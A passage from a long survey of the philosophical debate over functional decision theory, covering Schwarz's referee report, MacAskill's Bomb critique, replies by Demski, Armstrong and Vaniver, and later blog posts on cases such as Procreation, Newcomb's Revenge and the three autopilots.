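James objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them. He compared thought experiments to software tests. One states the problem exactly, runs each decision theory on it and compares the scores, and he claimed that only FDT passes every test. He said that a theory can't be tested if one may change the goals whenever it fails. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails all the tests in his post. He added that CDT and EDT have precise formulations to run, while FDT is still a sketch. He said that the hubris of FDT's defenders was another reason for its poor reception among philosophers, and gave James's comment as an example.

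### Procreation

FDT agents consider what would be true if FDT in general recommended an act, not just the effects of their own dispositions. Schwarz's second example, Procreation, is an objection to this feature of the theory. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that the man would not exist, and he highly values existing, even miserably. So FDT tells him to have children.

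Schwarz gives no figures, but whether the argument works depends on them. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to the man, a miserable one 60 and non-existence 0, and there is an even chance that his father was an FDT agent with the same choice. If FDT recommends having children, the man exists and is miserable, which is worth 60. If it recommends against having them, he has an even chance of existing happily, an expected value of 50. An FDT agent therefore has children. A CDT agent in the same position sees that he already exists, so he doesn't have children and gets the happy life worth 100.

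One reply is that the story cannot be right about the father. If FDT agents have children only to secure their own existence, the father needed the same motive, and so did his father, back to some ancestor who did not have it. James argued that the father therefore faced a different choice, which FDT would not link to the son's. Schwarz answered that the man only has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice, and may be mistaken. CDT and EDT can both handle such a belief without paradox. Schwarz said he was willing to be corrected by a proper application of FDT, but not by "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". FDT's defenders could not easily supply such an application, because FDT lacks a theory of similarity, as Levinstein and Soares admit, and whether the two choices count as outputs of the same function depends on that theory.

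Another reply is that the comparison is unfair. A commenter argued in January 2022 that the two agents face different payoffs, since not having children leads to a good life for the CDT agent but to no life for the FDT agent. *The omnizoid heighn FDT debate 1*, a later defence of FDT on LessWrong, similarly argues that if each man's father had followed the same theory as his son, the CDT agent's father would have had no children, the CDT agent would not exist, and FDT would win. On the other side of that debate, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* holds that being rational sometimes leaves agents worse off if the world penalises rational agents. This defends CDT, but it also means that the FDT agent's misery is no evidence that he chose irrationally, so Procreation is most useful against people who measure rationality by results.

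Yudkowsky and Soares had noticed the underlying difficulty. In a footnote, they imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. An FDT agent always loses this game, but a CDT agent may win. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that uses a copy of the CDT agent instead. The revised version of Procreation makes the same kind of substitution. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no principled and general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

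### Fair problems and Newcomb's Revenge

In the draft that Schwarz refereed, a problem was fair if the agent's beliefs were accurate and the outcome depended only on her "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". (The wording in the public preprint is slightly different, so he evidently read another version.) Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's act is evidence for the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would have been different had she acted differently, causal decision theorists will agree that this is the relevant kind of dependence but deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because they think the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

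Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents achieve more in many fair problems, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT. To count Newcomb's problem as fair, one must already accept that the prediction depends on the agent's behaviour in the relevant sense, which causal decision theorists reject.

Schwarz returned to the subject in a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, which was drawing comments by April 2023. He had found that many of his undergraduates took one box without being evidential decision theorists. They thought that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. Like other causal decision theorists, Schwarz accepts that committing before the prediction would be worthwhile. But he thinks such a commitment turns one's later self into an automaton that makes no decision, so he still denies that anyone can rationally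 *decide* to take one box.

Schwarz describes FDT as one of several theories that grow out of a further step, binding oneself in advance for every problem one could meet. His objection is a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but the demon has predicted what the agent would do in the *original* problem. The demon puts a million in the opaque box if the agent would take two boxes there and leaves it empty if she would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, so people who would take one box in the original get $1,000 and people who would take two get $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that one cannot say which disposition earns more without knowing which demon one is more likely to meet.

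Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered nearly the same case in their preprint, where a mind reader gives a million to anyone who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They set it aside because it punishes agents for what they would do in a different problem, which could happen to agents following any theory. Newcomb's original predictor bases the reward on its prediction of the choice the agent is now making, and this is a real difference that can be stated without mentioning FDT. Schwarz nevertheless calls the two cases "completely analogous", since both reward agents for having a certain disposition. A causal decision theorist can add that the boxes' contents are fixed in both cases, so the agent's present choice can't affect them.

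A commenter tried to break the tie by asking how common such problems are. The commenter argued that people constantly judge someone's character to decide whether to trust her, which resembles Newcomb's problem, but hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz agreed that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money, pleasure and years in prison. But he pointed out that they also care about other people, integrity and their reputation, and he suspected that much of the case for FDT depends on ignoring this.

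### Why Schwarz thought the paper was not ready

Several complaints in the referee report itself would still matter to someone who accepted FDT. One is that Yudkowsky and Soares state the theory in two different ways. In much of the paper, they evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. Many causal decision theorists define CDT that way, so FDT would be a version of CDT with unusual views about what would happen. Suppose the agent can see that the right-hand box is empty. In ordinary English, she would get nothing if she took only that box, but on this formulation FDT has to say that she would get a million. Schwarz allows that people can sometimes understand this claim in a way that makes it true, particularly if the predictor is highly reliable, but he wants an argument for it.

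Elsewhere, they evaluate an act by what would happen if FDT *recommended* it. The difference is clear in Blackmail, where the agent probably receives no demand if FDT recommends refusing. FDT therefore judges refusal mainly by a situation in which she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised the authors to use only this second formulation and to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act. The public preprint contains both formulations.

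The second formulation relies on counterpossibles about the agent's decision function. Schwarz knows of no good model for these, and he gives three reasons for concern:

- Mathematicians do suppose impossible things, for example when they assume that there is a largest prime in order to refute the idea. But they then accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT agents reasoned like this, they could conclude that if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the second box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million, or a round square.
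- The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while she supposes that the function has a different output. But arithmetic implies that it does not. She would then be certain of some statements and also certain that something they imply is false, which the rules of probability forbid.
- It is unclear how much else changes. If the agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, may she assume that it still gives its usual answers to others? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

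Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with mathematicians who reason about unproved claims does not remove these worries. Those mathematicians do not know whether the claim is false, whereas an FDT agent may already know what her function outputs and must still suppose that it outputs something else. The preprint's hand-drawn graphs avoid the first two problems, because an agent can set one variable and recalculate the rest without representing the axioms that rule out that setting. But somebody still has to decide which arrows to draw, which is Schwarz's third concern.

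The second concern also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by James Joyce applies to FDT. Representation theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Philosophers value them because they support a decision theory with general principles, not only with verdicts about cases. Joyce's theorem assumes that when an agent supposes that she performs an act, her probabilities remain coherent and she is certain that she performs it. Schwarz argues that FDT breaks both conditions. Supposing an impossible output makes the probabilities incoherent, and in Blackmail, an agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing thinks it unlikely that she refuses anything. Schwarz didn't insist on a theorem for FDT, but he objected to the claim that Joyce's applies.

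He also wondered why FDT needs impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here", which is true of some people and false of others, but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, that the agent imagine using a different decision function. They reply that she would also have to imagine everyone who predicts her actual function predicting the new one, which brings back the original difficulty. This reply seems too hasty if the predictor studied the agent herself, since the predictor would have seen a different person and predicted accordingly. It is more convincing in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, because changing one prisoner does not by itself change the other.

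Schwarz thought the authors should have discussed two earlier theories close to his suggestion, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. Cases like Blackmail and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma motivated both. The public preprint lists a 1994 article by Gauthier among its forerunners, but not *Morals by Agreement* or Fisher. A reader of the blog also mentioned a 1991 paper by John Leslie, who held that if someone with a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone, they ensure that the clone kills one too.

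Schwarz's last group of complaints is about FDT's rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as established that CDT and EDT both go wrong in familiar cases. Schwarz knows of no case in which he thinks a properly stated CDT goes wrong, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same of EDT. He also finds mistakes in how they describe the theories. For example, they write that causal decision theorists imagine the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when he imagines someone taking one box, he imagines her decision function choosing one box too. He adds that they rely on Pearl's account of CDT and ignore almost all the more detailed ones.

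He was equally puzzled by their claim that an EDT agent who is certain she will do something must do it. The preprint partly explains the claim by stipulating that EDT does not consider acts with a probability of zero. It also gives an example meant to show that the problem remains without certainty. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her, so she follows EDT and takes the $1, which makes her belief correct. But an EDT agent who starts out believing that she usually takes the $100 will take the $100 for the same reason, so the example shows that an EDT agent can get stuck taking the $1, but not that she must.

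### The hypothetical victim and the three autopilots

In the most popular reply on LessWrong, a user called dxu said that Schwarz had made a natural but false assumption about who "you" are in Blackmail. Suppose a superintelligence gives you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Kasparov at chess. The outcome depends on a game that never takes place, and the story could be told from the imaginary player's point of view. The person facing the blackmailer might likewise be real or hypothetical. If she pays, she is almost certainly real, but if she refuses, she is probably a hypothetical person whose refusal protects the real one.

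Another commenter in the thread took this to mean that predicting someone creates a conscious simulation of her. He objected that a blackmailer can judge a nervous man by his body language without creating a second mind. And if the victim might really be a simulation, even CDT could recommend refusing, because her refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave the real person alone. He then noticed that dxu's argument doesn't require simulations, but found it no better without them, because it requires the victim to doubt whether she exists at all, and the FDT paper never defends such a doubt. He thought it was too early to blame the paper's failure to persuade philosophers on their rigidity.

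Schwarz replied in May 2020 that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. He thought he saw what dxu meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice. He also restated his position more modestly, claiming only that FDT is counter-intuitive, that the arguments for it had not persuaded him, and that the paper had left it formally underdeveloped and presented it badly.

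The same month, a reader who signed as D offered a version of the transparent boxes without any large prize, which Schwarz tidied up. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out that under FDT he should return the $9, and that this amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Fred has the $20 and can keep it all. But under FDT he should return the $9, because returning it corresponds to ending up with $11 and keeping it corresponds to having received only $10.

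In November 2022, D returned with a case that troubled Schwarz more. An aircraft has three identical autopilots, and a circuit follows the majority's command so that one faulty unit cannot misdirect the plane. An autopilot that uses CDT can predict that the other two will almost certainly agree and outvote it. Its own command matters only if the others have failed, and in that case it would be best to land at the nearest airport. Each autopilot may therefore command an emergency landing, so the aircraft never reaches its destination even though nothing is wrong with it.

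Schwarz thought that much depended on details D had not given, and that a better design would have each unit decide as if the others weren't there. He then imagined three human pilots, with the same information, voting on whether to continue. Intuitively they should vote to continue, as EDT recommends, but CDT seems to recommend voting to divert. He called this "at first glance, perplexing" and noted that it seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that is relatively easy to set up. Four years earlier, he had written that such situations practically never arise. He also said that he wasn't sure arbitrary AI systems should follow CDT, and that it might be better to treat a unit in a larger system as part of one agent.

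None of this made him more favourable to FDT. D argued that an FDT autopilot would do even worse, because flying requires close attention to the instruments, and the autopilot would evaluate each command by imagining a past in which earlier commands had also been different. Schwarz found the worry plausible but wanted a simple example to confirm it.

### What happened to the paper

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have published a reply to Schwarz. The latest public version of their paper dates from May 2018 and still contains the claim about Joyce's theorem and the description of CDT that he disputed. In September 2024, the computer-science bibliography DBLP listed the paper only as a preprint.

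Levinstein and Soares's article comes closest to a revision. In it they treat Joyce's version of CDT more carefully and discuss counterpossibles more frankly, as Schwarz would have wanted. But the article began as a separate paper, and there is no evidence that they changed it because of his report. When the philosopher William MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong in 2019, he wrote that academic decision theorists had said little about FDT in public, and linked to Schwarz's report as the one exception.

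## William MacAskill's critique on LessWrong, 2019

MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* at the suggestion of Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI. Many AI decision theorists took functional decision theory (FDT) very seriously but academic decision theorists did not, and Shulman thought a note might help to explain the disagreement without taking up much of anyone's time. MacAskill apologised for writing less carefully than he would in a philosophy paper, and said he meant the note as a sign of respect for FDT's developers. He also warned that he was unlikely to have time for the comments, so his side of the exchange is mostly in the note itself, where he answers remarks that Abram Demski of MIRI had made on a draft.

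MacAskill considers FDT's problems fatal to the theory in its current form. He grants that a great deal of work might solve some of them, such as how to determine when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. But he thinks any version of FDT would fail in a case he calls Bomb.

### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

A man must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will certainly burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of him to predict his choice. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing in it. She gets only one prediction in a trillion trillion (10^24) wrong. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The man is the last person in the universe. He has a happy life, and he knows that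 he will never meet another agent or face another choice that someone has predicted.

Under both CDT and EDT, he should take Right, since he can see the bomb and his choice gives him no further evidence about it. Under FDT, he should take Left. If his algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, so there would be no bomb and he would save $100. MacAskill finds this much more implausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. Because the man is alone in the universe, a defender of FDT can't reply that he is protecting his reputation or deterring someone.

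MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If a decision-maker is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield, she should choose the act with the highest utility. She does not need a theory of expected utility because she has nothing to average over. MacAskill gives two replies to the possible objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain about the world: people are certain of whatever they count as evidence, and he could easily restate the principle for near-certainty.

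Several commenters thought Guaranteed Payoffs was much less innocuous than it looks. Stuart Armstrong, who had spoken at the 2015 conference, pointed out that it also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the agent is already safe in the city when he decides. Vaniver, a MIRI employee who had edited Levinstein and Soares's paper, gave a less dramatic example. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 if you call it correctly and lose $1 if you don't. Nobody enforces the bet, and the predictor pays only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. Being disposed to pay gains you 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average, while being disposed to back out gains you nothing. But once you have lost, paying would certainly cost you $1, so the principle requires you to back out.

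These examples show what one gives up by accepting the principle. But they are unlikely to trouble causal decision theorists, who already accept that not paying the driver is rational.

Another commenter suspected that Bomb relies on people's difficulty with tiny chances of terrible outcomes. The commenter thought most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and had a one in 10^24 chance of burning them to death, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and, optionally, making the predictor less reliable. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, always taking Left costs $10 on average and always taking Right costs $100. An FDT agent who sees the fine in the left box still takes that box, and loses $1,000 instead of $100. This sounds far less mad but violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly, so the objection does not depend on the horror of Bomb, which only makes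 it more vivid.

### Demski's defence of taking Left

Demski judges a policy by the expected utility it has under the prior, before the man knows what is in the box. Suppose the man values his life, including the avoidance of a painful death, at *V* dollars. The two simplest policies then have these expected costs:

- always take Right: $100
- always take Left: *V* × 10^−24

Left has the lower expected cost unless *V* is more than $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If the man values his life at $10 million, always taking Left has an expected cost of a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar. At that value, Left would still have the lower expected cost with a less reliable predictor, as long as she made fewer than one mistake in 100,000.

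Demski said that someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and then called the bet irrational. Vaniver compared MacAskill to someone who calls the victims of a plane crash fools for boarding.

MacAskill had seen the idea of judging choices by the prior in Demski's comments on his draft, and he responded with an example about sandwiches. Someone expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. MacAskill said that avocado is still the better choice according to her prior, but that she should obviously have the hummus.

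Demski replied that this misunderstands how the prior is used. An updateless agent uses it to evaluate policies, which can assign different acts to different observations. Suppose that before the tasting there is a 60% chance that she will turn out to prefer avocado, and that a sandwich is worth 1 if she prefers it and 0 if she doesn't. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6 and always choosing hummus 0.4, but choosing whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of 1. So the best policy according to the prior is one on which she chooses hummus if she learns that she prefers it. An updateless agent does use what it observes, and differs from an ordinary agent only when something in the world depends on what the agent would do after observing something else. Demski's reply answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, which involves such a dependence.

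Demski also proposed that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it. He calls this the problem's "construction", and says we should evaluate agents by how they deal with the whole construction. The construction of Bomb includes the prediction, the one in 10^24 chance of an error, and all the cases in which an agent who would take Left finds the box empty. With a perfect predictor, an agent who would take Left could never see the bomb, so nobody could put that agent in the situation.

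He restated the point in terms of game trees, which show every chance event and every choice. The best strategy for the whole tree includes taking Left, but taking Right is best within the branch the man has reached. Game theorists often require a strategy to be best within each branch too, but UDT does not.

### Why the arithmetic leaves MacAskill unmoved

A causal decision theorist can accept every number in this calculation and grant, as in Newcomb's problem, that the disposition is worth having. But the probability of 10^−24 applied before the agent looked in the box. He now knows that the bomb is there, so taking Left will kill him and taking Right will cost him $100. The policy saves money for people in situations other than his.

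Demski's comparison with the gambler overlooks that the man in front of the boxes can still save himself, while the gambler has nothing left to decide when he complains. Vaniver's passengers would be in a position like the man's if they were offered parachutes for $100 as the plane fell, and few people would think that boarding had been a mistake just because they accepted. A defender of FDT can reply that in Bomb, unlike on an ordinary flight, being willing to pay makes the danger likely. That is true, but it is again a reason for being disposed to refuse, and the two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason for actually refusing.

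Demski wrote that followers of CDT and EDT would regard Bomb as the same problem if MacAskill had simply said that Left means death and Right costs $100. For an FDT agent, that version would be a radically different problem, because it leaves out the prior. Demski's main point was that taking Left is optimal in a coherent sense, whether or not one accepts it as the right one. Guaranteed Payoffs cannot settle the disagreement over whether the prior matters, since it assumes that only the situation after the observation does. Vaniver conceded that an agent needs some justification for considering more than the causal effects of its act, and that the case for this "hasn't been as compelling as I'd like it to be".

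### What did the simulation see?

Armstrong called the Bomb thought experiment "a bit underdefined", because the predictor predicts the man's choice and also tells him her prediction. The answer depends on what the simulated man saw when he chose.

The predictor may have simulated the man seeing an empty left box. The simulated man would then take Left, and the predictor would leave the box empty. If the real man sees a bomb, she has made one of her rare mistakes, and his response to a bomb did not influence her prediction. His best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb, which costs him $100 only once in 10^24 cases. One commenter, who preferred to discuss UDT, pointed out that UDT therefore also recommends Right, which leaves MacAskill with no objection on this reading.

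If the simulated man saw a bomb, the theories recommend different choices, as MacAskill intended. But the real man now has some reason to wonder whether he is the simulation. Armstrong thought the man should therefore take Left, because by the probabilities in the story he is almost certainly the simulation. The commenter who preferred UDT was less sure that this helps. A selfish man can reason that if he is the simulation, he will cease to exist whatever he chooses, and that if he is real, Left will kill him, so he should take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me", and it makes an agent care about its copies. The commenter concluded that a version of the Bomb argument works, at least against using UDT as a theory for humans, but added that designers would have no good reason to build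 an AI with such selfish values.

Another participant replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening his eyes. The first commenter agreed, but said the person could still point out that he had made no such commitment, and admitted having no answer to this. The other participant then accepted that Right would be "rational" for that person, which brought the thread close to MacAskill's argument on this narrow point.

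FDT's sympathisers did not all defend taking Left for the same reason, and their reasons lead to different choices if the predictor did not use a simulation. Armstrong said that a man who knows she did not use one, and knows that she predicted Right, should take Right. By Demski's standard he should still take Left, provided that her prediction reliably tracks what he would do on seeing the bomb.

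The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) attacked the appeal to simulations again in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. We can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, in which case the man knows he is not the simulation. And if he were the simulation, he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to the man outside. This doesn't affect Demski's defence, which doesn't depend on the agent being unsure who he is.

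### Predictors who do not run the agent's algorithm

MacAskill next objects that FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor might consider only nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know how the agent has behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box in his favourite colour to tempt him. She does not run or model his algorithm in any of these cases. Her predictions need not be very accurate either, since with the usual prizes an EDT agent takes one box if the prediction is right more than 50.05% of the time. An FDT agent would presumably treat these correlations as merely statistical and take both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT.

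Armstrong and several others answered that two-boxing is correct if the predictor uses only nationality. One imagined a predictor who always fills the box for Scots and never for the English. An Englishman has no chance of the million whatever he does, so he may as well take the $1,000. If he knows his nationality and the predictor's rule, his choice gives him no evidence about what is in the box, so EDT also recommends two-boxing. Levinstein and Soares had accepted the same result in their example of a predictor who relies on eye colour.

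MacAskill's objection to FDT only works if the agent's choice is still evidence about the prediction, perhaps because the agent doesn't know which of his features the predictor used. Demski had some sympathy with the objection in this form. He agreed that FDT seems to take two boxes more often than one would like, and said that simple formal models of such theories confirm this. They fail, for example, when the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. But he doubted that anyone should want to take one box against every predictor who does better than chance. He suggested that a problem can be a Newcomb problem for EDT without being one for FDT, just as the transparent version is one for FDT but not for EDT.

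He also suggested that national habits might be related to the agent's algorithm. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this helps explain why they take two boxes. A Scot who had read it might think that if he chose differently, the rest of that 10% would too. Their switch would change a prediction based on how most Scots behave only if Scots were nearly evenly divided.

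MacAskill had anticipated that defenders of FDT might accept two-boxing in these cases. He replied that the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor reached her forecast. He also called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note", because without an account of when a prediction depends on an algorithm, nobody can say what FDT recommends even in its central examples.

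Demski answered that CDT takes the causal structure of a problem for granted in much the same way. He admitted that it may seem easier to learn what causes what than which facts depend on an algorithm, but questioned whether it always is. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact copy of itself might easily infer that it controls the copy. The robot could find it harder to discover that the two programs run on separate computers with no causal link.

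Demski went further and argued that CDT must eventually explain counterpossibles too, because physics is mathematics. A commenter objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would follow if someone suddenly changed its state. The commenter said this question has a definite answer, even if the change breaks a law of nature. Demski replied that he no longer endorsed his argument and that one has to say more than "physics is math". He still held that every decision theory faces the problem, but had withdrawn one of his main reasons for thinking so.

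### Sudden jumps in FDT's advice

MacAskill doubts that there is a sharp line between predictions and mere statistical regularities, a distinction FDT relies on. He imagines a physical process *S*, something like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, which both inclines people to take one box and causes money to be in the opaque box. In this case, an FDT agent takes both boxes. He then adds another agent, who inspects *S* and puts in the money if *S* is of the kind that produces one-boxers. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one box here, though it seems arbitrary to him that the other agent's involvement should matter.

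Vaniver denied that adding the intermediary would make an FDT agent take only one box. In the simplest graph of the second case, *S* still comes before the agent's decision and does not depend on it, so the agent takes both boxes either way.

MacAskill's second version is harder to answer. He imagines a series of cases in which *S* gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent making predictions. At some point FDT's advice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. Demski, Vaniver and Armstrong all replied that any theory which picks the best option will sometimes switch abruptly. For example, if the cheaper of two hotels gradually raises its price, a single penny will at some point make a traveller change her booking.

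The same can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent assigns probability *q* to the prediction depending perfectly on her algorithm, and otherwise regards the box's contents as fixed. Taking one box then gains her *q* × $1,000,000 in expectation and costs her $1,000. She should switch to taking one box when *q* passes 0.1%. The switch isn't strange, because the two options are equally good at that point.

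But this answers MacAskill only if the dependence comes in degrees or the agent is unsure about it. If a process either runs her algorithm or doesn't, and she knows every physical detail, one tiny change makes *q* jump from zero to one and the advantage of taking one box jump from −$1,000 to $999,000. The hotel's price never jumps like that. To avoid such a jump, FDT would need the theory of similarity that it still lacks.

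### Two calculators

The last of these objections is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. MacAskill adapts Yudkowsky and Soares's own example of two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign country and works the same way, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes a sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreigners use the sign the other way round, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and whether they run the same algorithm is a matter of interpretation.

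A simulation of the agent is a physical process, and whether it runs the agent's algorithm depends on how its outputs are interpreted. FDT recommends taking one box if it does and two if it doesn't. Philosophers have tried to say when a physical system performs a computation, usually by mapping the system's physical states onto the steps of the computation. But most of these accounts allow many mappings, so a single system runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings, the agent would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice.

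Armstrong agreed that FDT is indeterminate, but he did not think MacAskill's calculators show this. The calculators are isomorphic, since a simple relabelling of the outputs turns one into the other. If a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" whenever the agent outputs "two-box", the agent can still see that "one-box" and "une boîte" is the better pair. She chooses the description that is relevant to the prize and ignores differences in weight or power consumption. This seems right about the calculators, but MacAskill's example of the economy relies on far more contrived mappings, and Armstrong did not say which mappings are too contrived to count.

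Demski called the indeterminacy "a big challenge for FDT" and agreed that a good account of computation should not find many algorithms in everything. He pointed to versions of UDT, written in the logic of provability, which give an agent well-defined alternatives to consider, at least in simple models. He also said that he needs there to be facts about which computations occur for reasons unrelated to FDT, since he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on such facts. Readers who don't share this view of the mind will find the argument less convincing, and even those who do can doubt that the facts are as precise as FDT requires.

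Bentham's Bulldog raised the point again in 2026, asking what could link two algorithms that are similar but not identical. If they were linked to the extent that one algorithm's output is evidence about the other's, FDT would become an updateless form of EDT, which would one-box even if the predictor only checked for a gene that correlates with two-boxing. FDT therefore needs some other measure of similarity, and the blogger doubts that there is one.

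*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an Alignment Forum post published a few days later, responds by giving up the search for a general definition. Its author, who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, describes an agent that starts with whatever CDT recommends, then looks for relabellings that match its own decision process to something in the world. It tests them as a programmer would check whether two pieces of code do the same thing. It weighs each match by the probability that it is real, and departs from CDT only if it expects to gain. The agent can ignore the economy unless someone shows it a match it could use. It takes both boxes if the predictor relies on nationality or a gene, but one box if she runs a good simulation.

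This makes FDT's advice depend on what an agent can discover, so two agents in the same situation can rationally choose differently, which the author accepts. The proposal suits an engineer better than a philosopher who wants to know which choice is right whether or not the agent can tell.

### What FDT's defenders conceded

Demski's most general concession was that FDT was vague "partly by design". As he understood it, MIRI had meant the name to cover a family of theories. This explains why MacAskill could not find a precise theory in the paper, but it also supports his complaint, because Yudkowsky and Soares had presented FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT that achieves more utility than either.

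Demski also accepted MacAskill's objection that Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT does best in "fair" problems without being able to define them, agreeing that the paper had "dropped the ball here". He thought Yudkowsky and Soares could have stated the claim for single-player game trees, in which unfair problems cannot arise. UDT is optimal there by definition, since it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. Demski said he mostly did not endorse the claim that FDT does better where it departs from UDT.

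This is a clear case of an AI decision theorist narrowing a claim in reply to a philosopher. The narrower claim is precise, but it covers neither games with several players nor uncertainty about mathematics, which Demski described as a major part of the motivation for MIRI's work. Because it measures success by the prior, it also gives a causal decision theorist no new reason to take Left.

MacAskill also argued that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse judging acts with choosing a decision procedure, and that a "global" CDT could judge acts and procedures separately.

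### Bomb after 2019

Bomb became a standard test case. By July 2026, posts that linked to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* included *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025). *A Defense* was an attempt to refute some of MacAskill's points, as its author said when announcing it in the thread.

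The argument resumed in the summer of 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog repeated the case and added another. In the new case, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if she predicts that thirty years later you will cut off your own leg for no benefit. Under FDT, you should cut it off if losing the leg is less bad than staying asleep by a reasonable margin. The blogger finds this crazy because by then you have already been awake for thirty years.

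The new case removes one of the replies to Bomb. Someone who would cut off his leg can expect to be awake, so a defender cannot say that the situation is very unlikely. But the case also has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with waking in place of rescue and a leg in place of $1,000. Many people think it sensible to pay the driver. If they refuse to cut off the leg, they need to say whether they object to the principle or only to the size of the loss.

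Bentham's Bulldog also claimed that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. The post originally made an exception for Levinstein, but it was corrected to say that he does not adopt the theory. His paper with Soares is therefore weaker evidence that a philosopher had come to accept FDT than it first seemed.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares Bomb to ransomware, which has the same structure as mechanical blackmail. A criminal encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that it will pay $100, because attacking a company that refuses costs him money. The author accepts that a company that refuses will occasionally suffer a loss under a good policy, and doubts that the meaning of "rational" can settle whether to judge the policy or the single bad case. The comparison gives the predictor a motive that is missing from MacAskill's story. In that story the predictor is dead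 and the man who must choose will never deal with anyone again, so he has no future attacks to deter.

Five days later, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* called the debate an impasse and rewrote the case to remove the ambiguity that Armstrong had noticed. In the new version, Bomb*, the predictor forecasts what the man will do if he sees a bomb in the left box. The right box contains a glitter bomb that will take him hours to clean up. As the last person in the universe, he has little use for $100, but he would still want to avoid the cleanup.

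The author accepts that burning to death is not the rational choice in Bomb*, but recommends it anyway. The man should already have made a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance, and he takes Left out of loyalty to his past self. Anyone who makes this commitment acts as FDT recommends without having to believe that he can change what is in the box. Even so, the author doesn't think the idea ultimately succeeds.

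Causal decision theorists will ask whether a person who has resolved to take Left could still change his mind when he sees the bomb. The author calls this an empirical question about human psychology. One commenter thought that a person could justify taking Left only by being far more confident in FDT than anyone is entitled to be. Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT, by contrast did not want to concede that agents should force their future selves to be irrational until someone had ruled out a better account of rationality, under which agents could always act rationally.

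## Whether the two sides are answering the same question

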